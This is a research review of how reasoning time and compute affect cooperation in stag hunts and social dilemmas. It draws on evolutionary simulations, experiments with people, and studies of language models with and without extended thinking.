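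Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, analyse this model with payoffs 1 lower than in the table above and deliberation costs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The intuitive cooperator can be stable only if more than a quarter of games are repeated, and evolution favours it from about 30%. It deliberates only when the cost is at most 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of repeated games, because deliberating saves it a cost of 1 in each one-shot game and changes nothing in a repeated one. If 80% of games are repeated, that limit is 0.2.

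The model also shows why agents that defect on intuition don't deliberate in order to cooperate. In the repeated game, cooperating is better than defecting only if the partner cooperates too, and a partner with the same strategy cooperates only if it also deliberates. If 20% of games are repeated, and mutual cooperation in those games earns 3 more than mutual defection, deliberating gains an agent 0.6 on average when its partner always deliberates and nothing when its partner never does. If the partner will give up at most 0.5 to deliberate, it deliberates half the time, and the agent gains 0.3. If the agent will therefore give up only 0.3, its partner gains only 0.18 from deliberating, and so on down to zero. Bear and colleagues call this a "second-order coordination problem". It is a reason to pair slow reasoners with each other, since each one's deliberation is wasted unless the other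 also deliberates.

The collapse depends on how the costs vary. Jagau and van Veelen (2017), in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation*, show that with other cost distributions, evolution can also favour agents that defect on intuition and deliberate in order to cooperate. In an earlier summary (*PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*, 2016), they trace this to hump-shaped distributions, in which most costs lie near the middle. In the example above, suppose nearly all costs were close to 0.3. Two agents willing to deliberate at any cost up to 0.6 would almost always do so. Deliberating would then be worth almost 0.6 to each of them, so neither would have much reason to deliberate less. The cost of reasoning probably also clusters around one value for an AI agent that plays the same short game repeatedly.

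Jagau and van Veelen also let players see whether their partner deliberates, which gives players a strategic reason not to deliberate. An agent that cooperates without deliberating can't be checking whether it could get away with defecting, so others may prefer it as a partner. Fast reasoning loses this advantage if partners can't see each other's compute.

Bear and colleagues also consider deliberation that makes mistakes. If it identifies the game correctly 90% of the time, an intuitive cooperator that deliberates will sometimes mistake a repeated game for a one-shot one, defect, and lose 3. Once three quarters of games are repeated, the expected loss from these mistakes equals the expected saving in one-shot games, so deliberating has no benefit even if it carries no penalty of its own. Intuition can also be more accurate than Bear and Rand assumed. If it identifies the game correctly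 75% of the time, evolution still favours constant defectors when repeated games are very rare and intuitive cooperators when they are common. In between, it favours agents that act on their first impression and sometimes deliberate to correct it. In repeated games, deliberation makes these agents more cooperative. They also need a slow partner less, because a fast one will often cooperate too.

### Imitation and reinforcement can have opposite effects

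In *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, Mosleh and Rand (2018) placed 100 of these agents on a network where each played only with its neighbours. From time to time, one agent copied a neighbour's strategy, with high earners more likely to be copied. The fewer neighbours agents had, the fewer repeated games it took for intuitive cooperation to spread. With fewer than four neighbours, evolution favoured cooperation however rare repeated games were.

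Mosleh and Rand explain this by assortment, since copying between neighbours creates clusters like those of Skyrms's stag hunters. These clusters group agents by strategy, not by how long they think on a given occasion. Assortment also made agents less willing to give up payoff to deliberate. Deliberating helps an intuitive cooperator only by letting it defect in one-shot games, and defecting gains less against a partner with the same strategy, which is likely to defect too.

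Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini (2023), in *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning*, ran nearly the same simulation but had agents learn from their own rewards. After each round, an agent compared what cooperating and defecting had earned it and raised or lowered its probability of cooperating by 0.1. The effect of the network reversed, and agents with fewer neighbours now needed more repeated games before they learned to cooperate on intuition. Those with only two neighbours needed more than half of all games to be repeated. Agents were also willing to give up about twice as much payoff to deliberate as in Mosleh and Rand's simulations.

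Mastrandrea and colleagues leave the reason for the reversal open. Part of the reason may be that their agents learn nothing in a round unless they have tried both actions. An agent that always acts on intuition and cooperates 10% of the time will try both in 18% of rounds if it has two neighbours and in 88% if it has twenty. Under imitation this doesn't matter, because an agent can copy a successful neighbour without having tried that neighbour's action.

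One of the payoffs they print raises a doubt about the comparison. They give 4 for defecting against tit for tat in the repeated game, where Mosleh and Rand have 0. With a payoff of 4, no agent would ever gain by cooperating in that game. The 4 is probably a misprint, because their own deliberating agents learned to cooperate in the repeated game when it was common.

Dividing agents into small, closed groups could therefore help when a developer keeps and copies the best-scoring agents, which is something like imitation, but hurt when the developer trains each agent on its own rewards, which is reinforcement. Neither study tested a game with the risk of a stag hunt.

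### Sampling a partner or calculating the odds

*Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (Das Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2025) compares matched and mixed pairs of simple and sophisticated reasoners. Both types hold a belief about how likely their partner is to cooperate. The sophisticated type calculates the average payoff of each action and takes the better one. The simple type imagines trying each action once with a partner who cooperates with the believed probability, then picks whichever turned out better. Partners adjust their beliefs step by step to each other's expected choices until the beliefs settle.

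Two simple reasoners nearly always ended up cooperating, while two sophisticated ones could end up at either equilibrium. A population of simple reasoners could resist invasion by any small group of sophisticated ones, but in most versions of the game the reverse wasn't true.

Das Bairagya and Chakraborty's game differs from the usual stag hunt because defecting on a cooperator is the worst outcome of all. They argue that early humans cared so much about their reputation that they would rather be cheated than cheat. An agent that imagines cooperating and being let down may therefore still prefer to cooperate, if it also imagines defecting on a cooperator. A simple reasoner that expects cooperation with probability *x* cooperates with probability *x*(2 − *x*), which is higher than *x* unless *x* is 0 or 1. An expectation of 10% leads to 19% cooperation, an expectation of 19% leads to 34%,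 and so on.

With the stag hunt payoffs used so far, this upward pull disappears. An imagined stag hunt yields 4 or 0, and an imagined hare hunt yields 3 or 2. Stag scores higher exactly when the imagined partner hunts stag, so a simple reasoner hunts stag with probability *x* and expectations don't change. An agent that imagines each action twice and compares the averages hunts stag less often. If it expects its partner to hunt stag 90% of the time, it does so only 81% of the time, and two such agents drift towards hare unless they start out certain of stag. An agent that calculates exactly always hunts stag when the chance that its partner will is above 2/3, so it does better at 90%. As reasoning becomes more thorough, the chance of reaching stag can therefore fall before it rises.

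Applying the same belief-updating process to the usual payoffs also shows what happens in mixed pairs. The table gives the average payoff per player once beliefs settle, ignoring random fluctuations.

| Pair | Both start by expecting stag with probability 0.5 | Both start at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Two that imagine each action once | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| One that imagines, one that calculates | 2.00 | 4.00 |
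| Two that calculate | 2.00 | 4.00 |

When both agents start at 0.7, the mixed pair earns 4, compared with an average of 3.39 for the two matched pairs. The calculating agent hunts stag because 0.7 is above the threshold, and this raises the other agent's expectations. When both start at 0.5, the calculating agent leads its partner to hunt hare, and the mixed pair earns about 0.13 less than the matched pairs' average. These results don't contradict the sorting formula, which assumes that an agent plays the same way with every partner.

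The simple reasoner may still use a lot of compute. It looks at little evidence per step, but unlike a fast language model that answers at once, it knows its partner's type and can repeat the process thousands of times before its beliefs settle.

### Reinforcement learners in a stag hunt

Agents that learn only from rewards often end up hunting hare. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) attributes this to what a player loses when its partner departs from an equilibrium. For example, suppose two agents using the memory rule above remember 4 for stag and 2.5 for hare, with a learning rate of 0.5, and one of them tries hare once. Its partner gets 0, so the partner's memory of stag falls to 2 and it switches to hare. The first agent goes back to stag, gets 0, and also switches. Neither will return to stag unless it experiments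 again. But if one of two hare hunters tries stag, it gets 0 while its partner gets 3 instead of 2, which strengthens the partner's habit of hunting hare.

A slower learning rate makes stag hunting less fragile. At a rate of 0.1, the first accident would lower the partner's remembered payoff from stag only from 4 to 3.6, and the partner would keep hunting stag. So two agents that think for the same amount of time may coordinate differently because one adjusts faster to recent results.

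Making agents more risk-seeking can also shift the long-run outcome from the equilibrium with the best worst case (hare, in the stag hunt) to the one with the highest payoff (stag), according to *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026). Attitudes to risk are often modelled by having agents maximise the average of e^(*θu*), where *u* is the payoff and a positive *θ* means that they seek risk. With *θ* = 1, an agent in the stag hunt used here would hunt stag if the probability that its partner did so was at least 0.16. A risk-neutral agent would require 0.67, and an equally risk-averse one 0.96. If training made a slow reasoner more cautious than a fast one, it could hunt stag less often because of that caution rather than because it thought for longer.

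*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's caution from its precision, which is how reliably it picks the action it expects to earn more. The paper's agents performed competitively in self-play, with partners trained the same way, and did better in cross-play with different partners than agents trained to find a Nash equilibrium. Precision is one way to represent compute, if a fast reasoner makes more random errors than a slow one.

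In a common version of this idea, which Gonzales and colleagues describe, an agent that expects its partner to hunt stag with probability *q* hunts stag itself with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−precision × (3*q* − 2))),

where 3*q* − 2 is the average gain from stag over hare with the payoffs used here. If both agents have a precision of 1, each ends up hunting stag about 20% of the time, and they earn 1.92 on average. Two agents with a precision of 10 can settle on almost always hunting stag, which earns them about 4, or on almost never doing so, which earns 2.

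A mixed pair can't settle on stag. Even if the noisy agent were certain its partner would hunt stag, it would do so itself only 73% of the time. That is just above the threshold, so the precise agent would hunt stag 87% of the time. But when the noisy agent responds to that 87%, its own rate drops to 65%, which is below the threshold, and both agents shift towards hare. They average 1.94 points. If the precise agents would otherwise have hunted stag together, the two matched pairs would average 2.96, so mixing lowers the average by about a point per player. It lowers the average by almost nothing if the precise agents would have hunted hare anyway.

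In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) ran matched and mixed pairs of agents in an actual stag hunt, and mixing helped. One type of agent used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which an agent estimates the value of each action from its rewards. The other type, meant to represent an expert human, knew the payoffs from the start and did not learn. Two stag hunters got 3 each, and two hare hunters got 1 each. If only one agent hunted stag, it got 0 and the hare hunter got 2. Stag is then the better choice if the partner hunts it more than half the time.

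When agents had no memory of earlier rounds, two Q-learners settled on hare. Two informed agents reached stag, and so did a Q-learner paired with an informed agent. The mixed pair therefore earned about 3 per player, compared with an average of 2 across the two matched pairs. When Q-learners could base their choices on the last two rounds, a pair of them ended up choosing stag about half the time instead of settling on hare.

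The informed agent succeeded because it assumed that its partner would play the best reply to whatever it chose. Stag would then lead to stag and a payoff of 3, and hare would lead to hare and a payoff of 1, so it always chose stag. This reasoning is unsound in a single simultaneous game, because the partner can't see the choice it is supposed to reply to. Over thousands of rounds, though, the Q-learner finds that stag earns 3 against this agent and hare only 2, so it switches to stag and the assumption comes true. An agent that reasoned just as carefully but concluded that hare was safer would have taught the same Q-learner to hunt hare.

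## Experiments on people: time pressure and groups sorted by ability

Simulated agents follow learning rules that a programmer chose, so experiments on people are a useful check on how partners affect each other. In some, researchers rush part of the group and compare its choices with those of unrushed participants. In others, they measure reasoning ability and then group people with partners of similar or different ability. None of the experiments below paired rushed people with unrushed ones in a stag hunt, and reasoning ability isn't the same as thinking time.

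### Stag hunts with a ten-second limit

Belloc and colleagues tested in Rome whether thinking time changes how people play a stag hunt. Of their 185 students, 97 could take as long as they liked and 88 had ten seconds for each choice. Each student played four one-shot stag hunts, each with a different partner, and learned the results only at the end. Students without a limit took 16.65 seconds on average and chose stag 52.32% of the time. Those with a limit took 8.55 seconds on average and chose stag 62.85% of the time.

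The evidence for a real difference is only moderate. The gap is 10.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.25 points, clustered by student because each student made several choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 21 points. Belloc and colleagues also dropped 29 choices that missed the ten-second limit, about 8% of the rushed students' choices. If all 29 had been hare, the rushed students' stag rate would have been 57.7% and the gap about half as large. Based on a supplementary check, Belloc and colleagues report that their conclusion doesn't depend on the dropped choices.

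The payoffs mattered more than the time limit. The stag rate was about 27 percentage points higher in the safest of the four games (threshold 5/8) than in the riskiest (threshold 7/8).

The study did not compare mixed with matched pairs. Every session was either all rushed or all unrushed, and the researchers paired students only afterwards, to calculate payments. Because no student could react to another's choices, the sorting formula still applies directly. With the payoffs used so far and equal numbers of rushed and unrushed players, full sorting would gain only about 0.008 points per player over random pairing. Even with a gap of 21 points, sorting would gain only 0.03, while rushing everybody would gain about 0.14.

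*A Social Heuristics Hypothesis for the Stag Hunt*, an earlier working paper (Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues, 2017), explains the higher stag rate of rushed students by assuming that they follow the convention of daily life and that this convention is stag. People who deliberate instead act on their own guess of how likely their particular partner is to hunt stag, and these guesses vary widely. If the guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, deliberating students would have hunted stag only a quarter of the time on average, so the unrushed students must have been fairly optimistic about their partners. The researchers did not measure the everyday convention, and if it were hare, the same theory would predict that time pressure lowers the stag rate.

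According to the working paper, the effect came mostly from less experienced participants, and rushed students responded less to changes in the payoffs. The gap between rushed and unrushed players should therefore be widest in the riskiest games. The stag hunt used so far has a threshold of 2/3, which makes it a little safer than the Rome average of 3/4, so the gap in that game might be smaller than 10.5 points.

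### The dispute over intuitive cooperation

The Rome experiment draws on a disputed theory. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak proposed that people cooperate by intuition, out of everyday habit, and become selfish only when they reflect. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* summarises their series of studies, in which they found more cooperation when they encouraged intuition than when they encouraged reflection.

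*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, intuition raised cooperation only in games where self-interest was always the best option. That is true of a one-off prisoner's dilemma but not of a stag hunt. Rand's analysis therefore suggests that time pressure should not affect stag hunting, but Belloc and colleagues found that it did. They suggest this is because the earlier studies of games where cooperation can be in a player's interest used repeated or sequential play, in which people can see what their partner has done and so depend less on trust. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single experiment.

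Even in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. *Is intuition really cooperative?* counts 27 studies in Rand's collection that manipulated decision time. Groups independent of the original authors ran 12 of them, and none of the 12 found that time pressure increased cooperation. The paper's own experiment did find an increase, which it presents as the first independent confirmation. But *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* reports no significant difference between rushed and delayed participants (*p* = 0.65). A later meta-analysis found an overall effect of intuition, but no discernible effect without the six experiments that had encouraged people to rely on emotion over reason. Capraro warns that such instructions may lead participants to choose whatever they think the intuitive choice is supposed to be.

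The ten-second limit is also a weak way to make people decide intuitively. Capraro points out that people can think for as long as they like on the instruction screen before the clock starts, and that ten seconds is long for a snap judgement. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, the time limit applied to the instruction screen, which also showed the choice. Under this much greater time pressure, people cooperated less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Moderate and extreme time pressure may therefore have opposite effects, which an experiment with only two time limits (or, for a language model, two compute settings) could miss.

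People also differ in how long they choose to think. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation* pools eight studies with 5,232 participants. Those who cared a lot about others were quick to cooperate, those who cared mainly about themselves were quick to defect, and those with weaker preferences took longer. Pairing these people by response time would put both committed cooperators and committed defectors in the fast group, so even perfect sorting by speed might do little to bring cooperators together.

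### Groups sorted by ability in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, compared groups sorted by ability with mixed ones. In Heidelberg, 214 people took a Raven test, a common measure of reasoning ability in which people choose the missing piece of a visual pattern. Two days later they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, 108 of them in sessions with only higher scorers or only lower scorers, and 106 in mixed sessions. The researchers didn't tell participants how they had formed the groups, and only one participant guessed that it might involve intelligence.

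In each round, each player got 48 if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round, the pair had a 0.75 chance of playing another. When a game ended, everyone moved to a new random partner, for up to 42 games.

Like the repeated game from Skyrms described earlier, this one becomes a stag hunt if each player chooses between always defecting and cooperating until the partner defects. Two conditional cooperators then average 48 per round, and two constant defectors average 25. When the types meet, the cooperator averages 21.75 and the defector 31.25. Conditional cooperation is the better choice if the partner is a conditional cooperator with probability above 0.16, so cooperating is far less risky than in the stag hunt used so far. *Coordination and Cooperation* reports that people who hunt stag in a simple stag hunt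 are significantly more likely to cooperate in repeated games, which is another reason to compare the two games.

Ability didn't predict whether participants cooperated in the first round, but differences appeared as they learned. Over the first 20 games, the high-ability sessions cooperated about 10 percentage points more than the mixed sessions and earned 2.5 units more per round. The low-ability sessions cooperated about 22 points less than the mixed sessions and earned 5.6 units less. Mixing therefore helped the low-ability players and somewhat hurt the high-ability players, but mixed sessions earned about 1.5 units more per round than the average of the two sorted kinds. In the later games this advantage was about 2 units, because the low-ability sessions stayed just as far behind while the high-ability sessions no longer had a significant lead.

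The sorting formula, which holds behaviour fixed, predicts the opposite for a stag hunt. Mixing raised the average payoff because low-ability players learned to cooperate faster when some of their partners had high ability. Players were more likely to start a new game by cooperating if their earlier partners had done so, and low-ability players met more such partners in mixed sessions.

Proto and colleagues also estimated each participant's strategy and how often they departed from it by mistake. They distinguished slips, in which a player picks the wrong action, from losing track, in which a player responds wrongly to what happened in the last round.

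| | High ability, sorted | High ability, mixed | Low ability, sorted | Low ability, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always defect" fits best, alone or tied | 6.0% | 8.4% | 29.0% | 13.4% |
| Chance of a slip | 2.8% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 4.2% |
| Chance of losing track | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 2.0% |

The low-ability players changed most. In mixed groups, they made fewer mistakes and were less than half as likely to defect in every round as in groups sorted by ability. High-ability players were less likely to keep cooperating after a partner defected on them when they were in mixed groups.

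To explain the harshness, Proto and colleagues model a population in which players sometimes make mistakes and strategies that earn more become more common. As mistakes become more frequent, more starting conditions lead to everyone always defecting, and when mistakes are frequent enough, no other strategy survives. The benefit of mixing may therefore depend on the proportions. A few error-prone players among many careful ones can learn to cooperate, but a large error-prone majority could lead the careful players to defect too.

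The low threshold probably also helped, because cooperating in Heidelberg was worthwhile even with a fairly unreliable partner. In the last section's example, the noisy agent couldn't hunt stag reliably enough for its precise partner to keep hunting it. The experiment is good evidence that mixing can help weaker reasoners learn, but we can't assume it would in a riskier game.

### When partners know each other's ability

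The gain from mixing may also depend on players not knowing how intelligent their partners are. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players were less trusting of partners with lower ability. Disclosure also disrupted play in the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. When the two outcomes were not very unequal, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred.

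Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, gave a Raven test to 780 students in Arizona and put them in groups of three, either all from the top half of scores, all from the bottom half, or mixed. They too told people whom they were playing with, in this case which half each group member came from. In each of ten rounds, every member chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to 70% of the group's average won $6. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, but a player who expects the others to choose high numbers does better with a number above 0.

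As in Heidelberg, ability made no significant difference at the start. In the last two rounds, all three members chose 0 in 29.3% of cases in high-ability groups, 12.7% in low-ability groups and 14.5% in mixed groups. The mixed groups were 6.5 percentage points below the average of the high-ability and low-ability groups. Given the standard errors Gill and Prowse report, a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

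Reaching equilibrium didn't increase a group's total earnings, because the prize was $6 however the members played. Each group earned an average of $2 per member per round, so mixing could only change who got the money. High-ability members of mixed groups earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds than low-ability members. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether mixing lowers the average payoff in a stag hunt, but it shows how better reasoners can profit from mixing in a competitive game. In the Heidelberg experiment, where players could gain together, the better reasoners earned less when groups were mixed.

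Gill and Prowse also estimated how many steps ahead each participant reasoned. High-ability participants reasoned further on average when their opponents also had high ability, but low-ability participants didn't adjust to their opponents. So a player's depth of reasoning can depend on the partner, which a fixed label such as "slow reasoner" leaves out.

### Ability and patience in a repeated stag hunt

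*Patience, Cognitive Skill, and Coordination in the Repeated Stag Hunt* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2013) used an actual stag hunt with the same threshold as the game discussed so far. Two stag hunters got $0.75 each, a lone stag hunter got nothing, and a hare hunter got $0.50 whatever the partner did. The researchers paired students at random for ten rounds and analysed the choices of 167 of them. After each round, players saw only their own earnings. Stag hunters could work out from this what their partner had done, but hare hunters couldn't, which gave players an extra reason to hunt stag.

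Players hunted stag 64% of the time, and both partners did so in 55% of rounds. If partners had chosen independently, both would have hunted stag in only 41% of rounds, so they were adjusting to each other. Players hunted stag again 96% of the time after both partners had hunted it, but only 51% of the time after hunting it alone.

Ability, again measured with a Raven test, had no significant effect on stag hunting or earnings, but the estimate for pairs is imprecise. Raising both partners' ability by one standard deviation lowered the estimated chance that both chose stag by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 7.7, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The analysis also used each pair's average ability. One strong and one weak reasoner can have the same average as two middling ones, so we can't use it to determine whether a mismatch in ability does harm.

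Patience did help pairs coordinate. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues measured it by asking students to choose between $10 the next day and a larger sum a week later. When both partners were one standard deviation more patient, the chance of joint stag was 13 to 15 points higher and the pair earned $1.00 to $1.20 more in total. Patient players were only slightly more likely than impatient ones to hunt stag, but they switched less often between stag and hare, which made it easier for a partner to coordinate with them.

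The less patient partner seems to have mattered most. When Al-Ubaydli and colleagues replaced the pair's average patience with the less patient member's, the result generally became stronger. When they used the more patient member's, it was no longer significant. This favours pairing people of similar patience. Suppose both partners choose stag 70% of the time if both are patient and 50% of the time otherwise. Two patient and two impatient people would then average 60% if paired by patience, but 50% in mixed pairs. Sorting people by ability would probably not have the same effect, because the correlation between ability and patience in this sample was only 0.07.

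## Whether extra reasoning changes what a language model chooses

Researchers can only push people to think for more or less time, but they can switch a language model's reasoning on or off while keeping nearly everything else the same. If switching it doesn't change how often the model hunts stag, matching players by compute won't improve coordination in one-off games. Most of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, where turning on reasoning changes how often a model cooperates only slightly, but using a different model can change it a great deal.

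### The same model with and without thinking

Three of the comparisons in Affonso's study are relevant here: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's V3 against its reasoning model R1.

| Model | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 39.3% | 67.9% | 3.7% |
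| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 26.5% | 50.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.0% | 54.8% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |

These rates cover ten games, including four prisoner's dilemmas and three games about contributing to a common fund, but no stag hunt. If we treat the trials as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of thinking is −5.2 to +4.2 percentage points for Haiku, −5.5 to +1.5 for Gemini, and +1.0 to +10.2 for DeepSeek. Only the DeepSeek interval excludes zero, and that comparison is between two models whose training also differs.

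Suppose the same gaps appeared in the stag hunt used so far. Even with a gap of 5.5 points, which is at the edge of the intervals for Haiku and Gemini, fully sorting equal numbers of thinking and non-thinking copies would gain only about 0.002 points per player.

Thinking may matter more after a partner has defected. Haiku and Gemini were both less likely to cooperate after a defection when thinking was on. If Gemini's rates carried over to a repeated stag hunt, the chance that at least one partner would try stag after both had hunted hare in the previous round would be 21% without thinking and 13% with it. Pairs of slow reasoners would therefore take longer to stop hunting hare. The evidence is weak, because rounds within one game depend on each other and R1 was much more likely than V3 to cooperate after a defection.

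Thinking raised the score for strategic depth in all three comparisons. That score comes from games that call for several steps of reasoning, such as a number-guessing contest like the one Gill and Prowse used. The extra computation therefore affected how the models played, even though it barely changed how often they cooperated.

The two settings also differed less than their labels suggest. Models with thinking off still wrote visible text while deciding, up to a limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 16,384 for the thinking models. A model that writes out its reasons before choosing is already a fairly slow reasoner, so removing written reasoning altogether may have a larger effect. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), which covers four social dilemmas, models without explicit reasoning behaved very differently from one run to the next, and an average cooperation rate can hide that variation.

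### What the all-pairs games can show about stag hunting

The 16 models played one another in 120 pairings, and also played copies of themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, models that usually cooperated did so less often when their partner tended to defect. Most models cooperated with other models about as often as with their own copies, or less often. Mixed pairs can therefore do worse than the partners' usual cooperation rates would suggest, because the more cooperative partner starts cooperating less. But the models came from different companies, and this pattern doesn't show that compute is the cause.

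Coordination rates varied much less across models than cooperation rates did, staying between 0.62 and 0.85 for all 25 models. The coordination rate is weak evidence about stag hunting, because it counts both players choosing hare as a success. It also combines results from six games, including matching pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't.

Affonso also defines a measure for the share of rounds in which a model picks the option with the better equilibrium payoff. In a stag hunt, this would be the stag rate, or how often the model picks stag. Affonso doesn't report this rate for any model or pair, but the published dataset contains every round, so it should be possible to calculate it for the pairs with and without thinking.

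The estimates would be rough because each pairing plays only five trials of each stag hunt. Each trial lasts ten rounds with the full history visible. A pair that settles on stag or hare early will probably keep repeating it, so the fifty rounds amount to little more than five independent observations. If a pair settled on stag in three of the five trials, the 95% interval for its true rate of settling on stag would run from 23% to 88%.

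Some pairings may have fewer than five trials. Affonso reports 54,560 trials from the all-pairs design and about 3,300 more from the tests of nine frontier models, but gives a total of 51,906. The supplement's counts for individual models do add up to 51,906, but only 47,969 of those trials belong to models in the all-pairs design, so about an eighth of the planned trials are missing. Affonso excluded answers that the software couldn't read, but these were below 1%, too few to explain the gap.

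### How much depends on the company

Affonso concludes that the company that made a model matters more than reasoning, but bases this on averages and ranges, without a formal test. Calculations from the printed cooperation rates show that the company accounts for about 40% of the variance between the 25 models, and the thinking label for about 1%. But sorting the models into seven groups at random would account for 25% on average, and only three models are labelled as thinking. Cooperation rates among OpenAI's eight models alone range from 1.5% to 53.7%.

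The differences between models are much clearer. Za, Panos and Čuhel's *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* also found that behaviour varied substantially across seven frontier models. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most, but it played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat. Among the 16 models that also played one another, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. If stag rates differed by that much, sorting equal numbers of those two models into same-model pairs would gain 0.23 points per player, about a hundred times as much as sorting by a 5.5-percentage-point effect of thinking.

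### A simple game that older models misread

The clearest apparent benefit of reasoning is in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* by de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026). They compared three older models that don't reason at length (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three newer ones that do (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2). Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. They varied the partner's reputation, strategy and the facial expression it showed after each round.

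They also used a *harmony game*, in which cooperating is always better. A player who cooperates gets 8 if the partner cooperates and 7 if the partner defects, while a player who defects gets 7 or 3 in the same two cases. The older models cooperated about 60% of the time, and the newer ones always did. GPT-4o defected once and wrote that both players had defected in the previous round, so defecting again was "likely safer". Claude 3.5 once wrote that defecting would guarantee it at least 7 points, but it could have got 3.

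To test whether the extra thinking was responsible, de Melo and colleagues set the newer models' reasoning effort to its minimum and ran the harmony game once in each of the 18 conditions. The models still cooperated, except once, when Claude defected in the fifth round against a partner that had defected four times. Claude explained that this might push the partner to change. Its reasoning accounted for the fact that it could end up with only 3 points, so it hadn't misread the payoffs. GPT-5.2 made the right choices but sometimes described the payoffs less accurately than before.

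Most of the improvement remained when the newer models did little thinking, which suggests that the improvement came largely from training. The minimum effort setting may still have included some reasoning, and de Melo and colleagues call for an experiment that varies one model's reasoning budget in steps. Long reasoning also wasn't enough by itself. None of the six open models they tested, including two with "Thinking" in their names, cooperated fully in the harmony game.

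The older models' mistake, copying their partner's last choice, might do no harm in a stag hunt. In the harmony game, copying is wrong whenever the partner has just defected. In a stag hunt, it is the right response to a partner that will repeat its choice, so a model could coordinate well by copying alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the change between generations depended on the company. Claude's overall cooperation rate was 56.8% in the older model and 56.7% in the newer one, while OpenAI's rose from 42.9% to 54.4%. Another flaw in the comparison is that the researchers asked the newer models to explain every choice. They had avoided this in the main runs with the older models because it can change behaviour.

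Studies can differ on whether the same model counts as a reasoning model. Affonso lists Gemini 3 Flash as a non-thinking model, while de Melo and colleagues ran it with thinking set to high and classed it as a reasoning model. Affonso reports that the Gemini 3 family always defected in the final round. In de Melo and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 55 of 90 final rounds when paired with generous partners. Thinking might explain the difference, but so might the payoffs, the cover story or the partner's reputation.

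### Reasoning models that contributed less

An earlier study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. Groups of seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent got 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another.

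The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. OpenAI's early reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at high effort. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

The three effort settings of o3-mini are a better test of compute. Contributions rose with effort, but payoffs fell. If nobody contributed or punished, each agent would get 40 tokens per round, and each token contributed adds 0.6 to the total. The third column of the table is an estimate, based on these figures, of the agents' payoffs without punishment.

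| Effort of o3-mini | Average contribution | Payoff without punishment | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 |

An agent could spend one token to take three from another agent as punishment. As reasoning effort increased, o3-mini punished more relative to how much it rewarded. At high effort, the agents earned less than if they had all contributed nothing, though this setting had only one run and the other two had five each. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, but the o3-mini results suggest that the cooperation rate can rise with compute while the average payoff falls.

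Punishment can also make this game resemble a stag hunt. In a group of seven, an agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15.4 tokens, after subtracting its lost share of the return. If each of the other six spent one token to punish it, it would lose 18. Contributing is then the better choice only for an agent that expects the others to punish free riders.

### What could reconcile the results

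The results may disagree partly because the games differ. In a public goods game without punishment, a player always does better by keeping their tokens, while in the harmony game a player always does better by cooperating. A model that gets better at finding the dominant action will therefore look more selfish in the first game and more cooperative in the second. Neither result carries over to a stag hunt, which has no dominant action. The difference between games doesn't explain everything, since R1 cooperated more than V3, and o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort.

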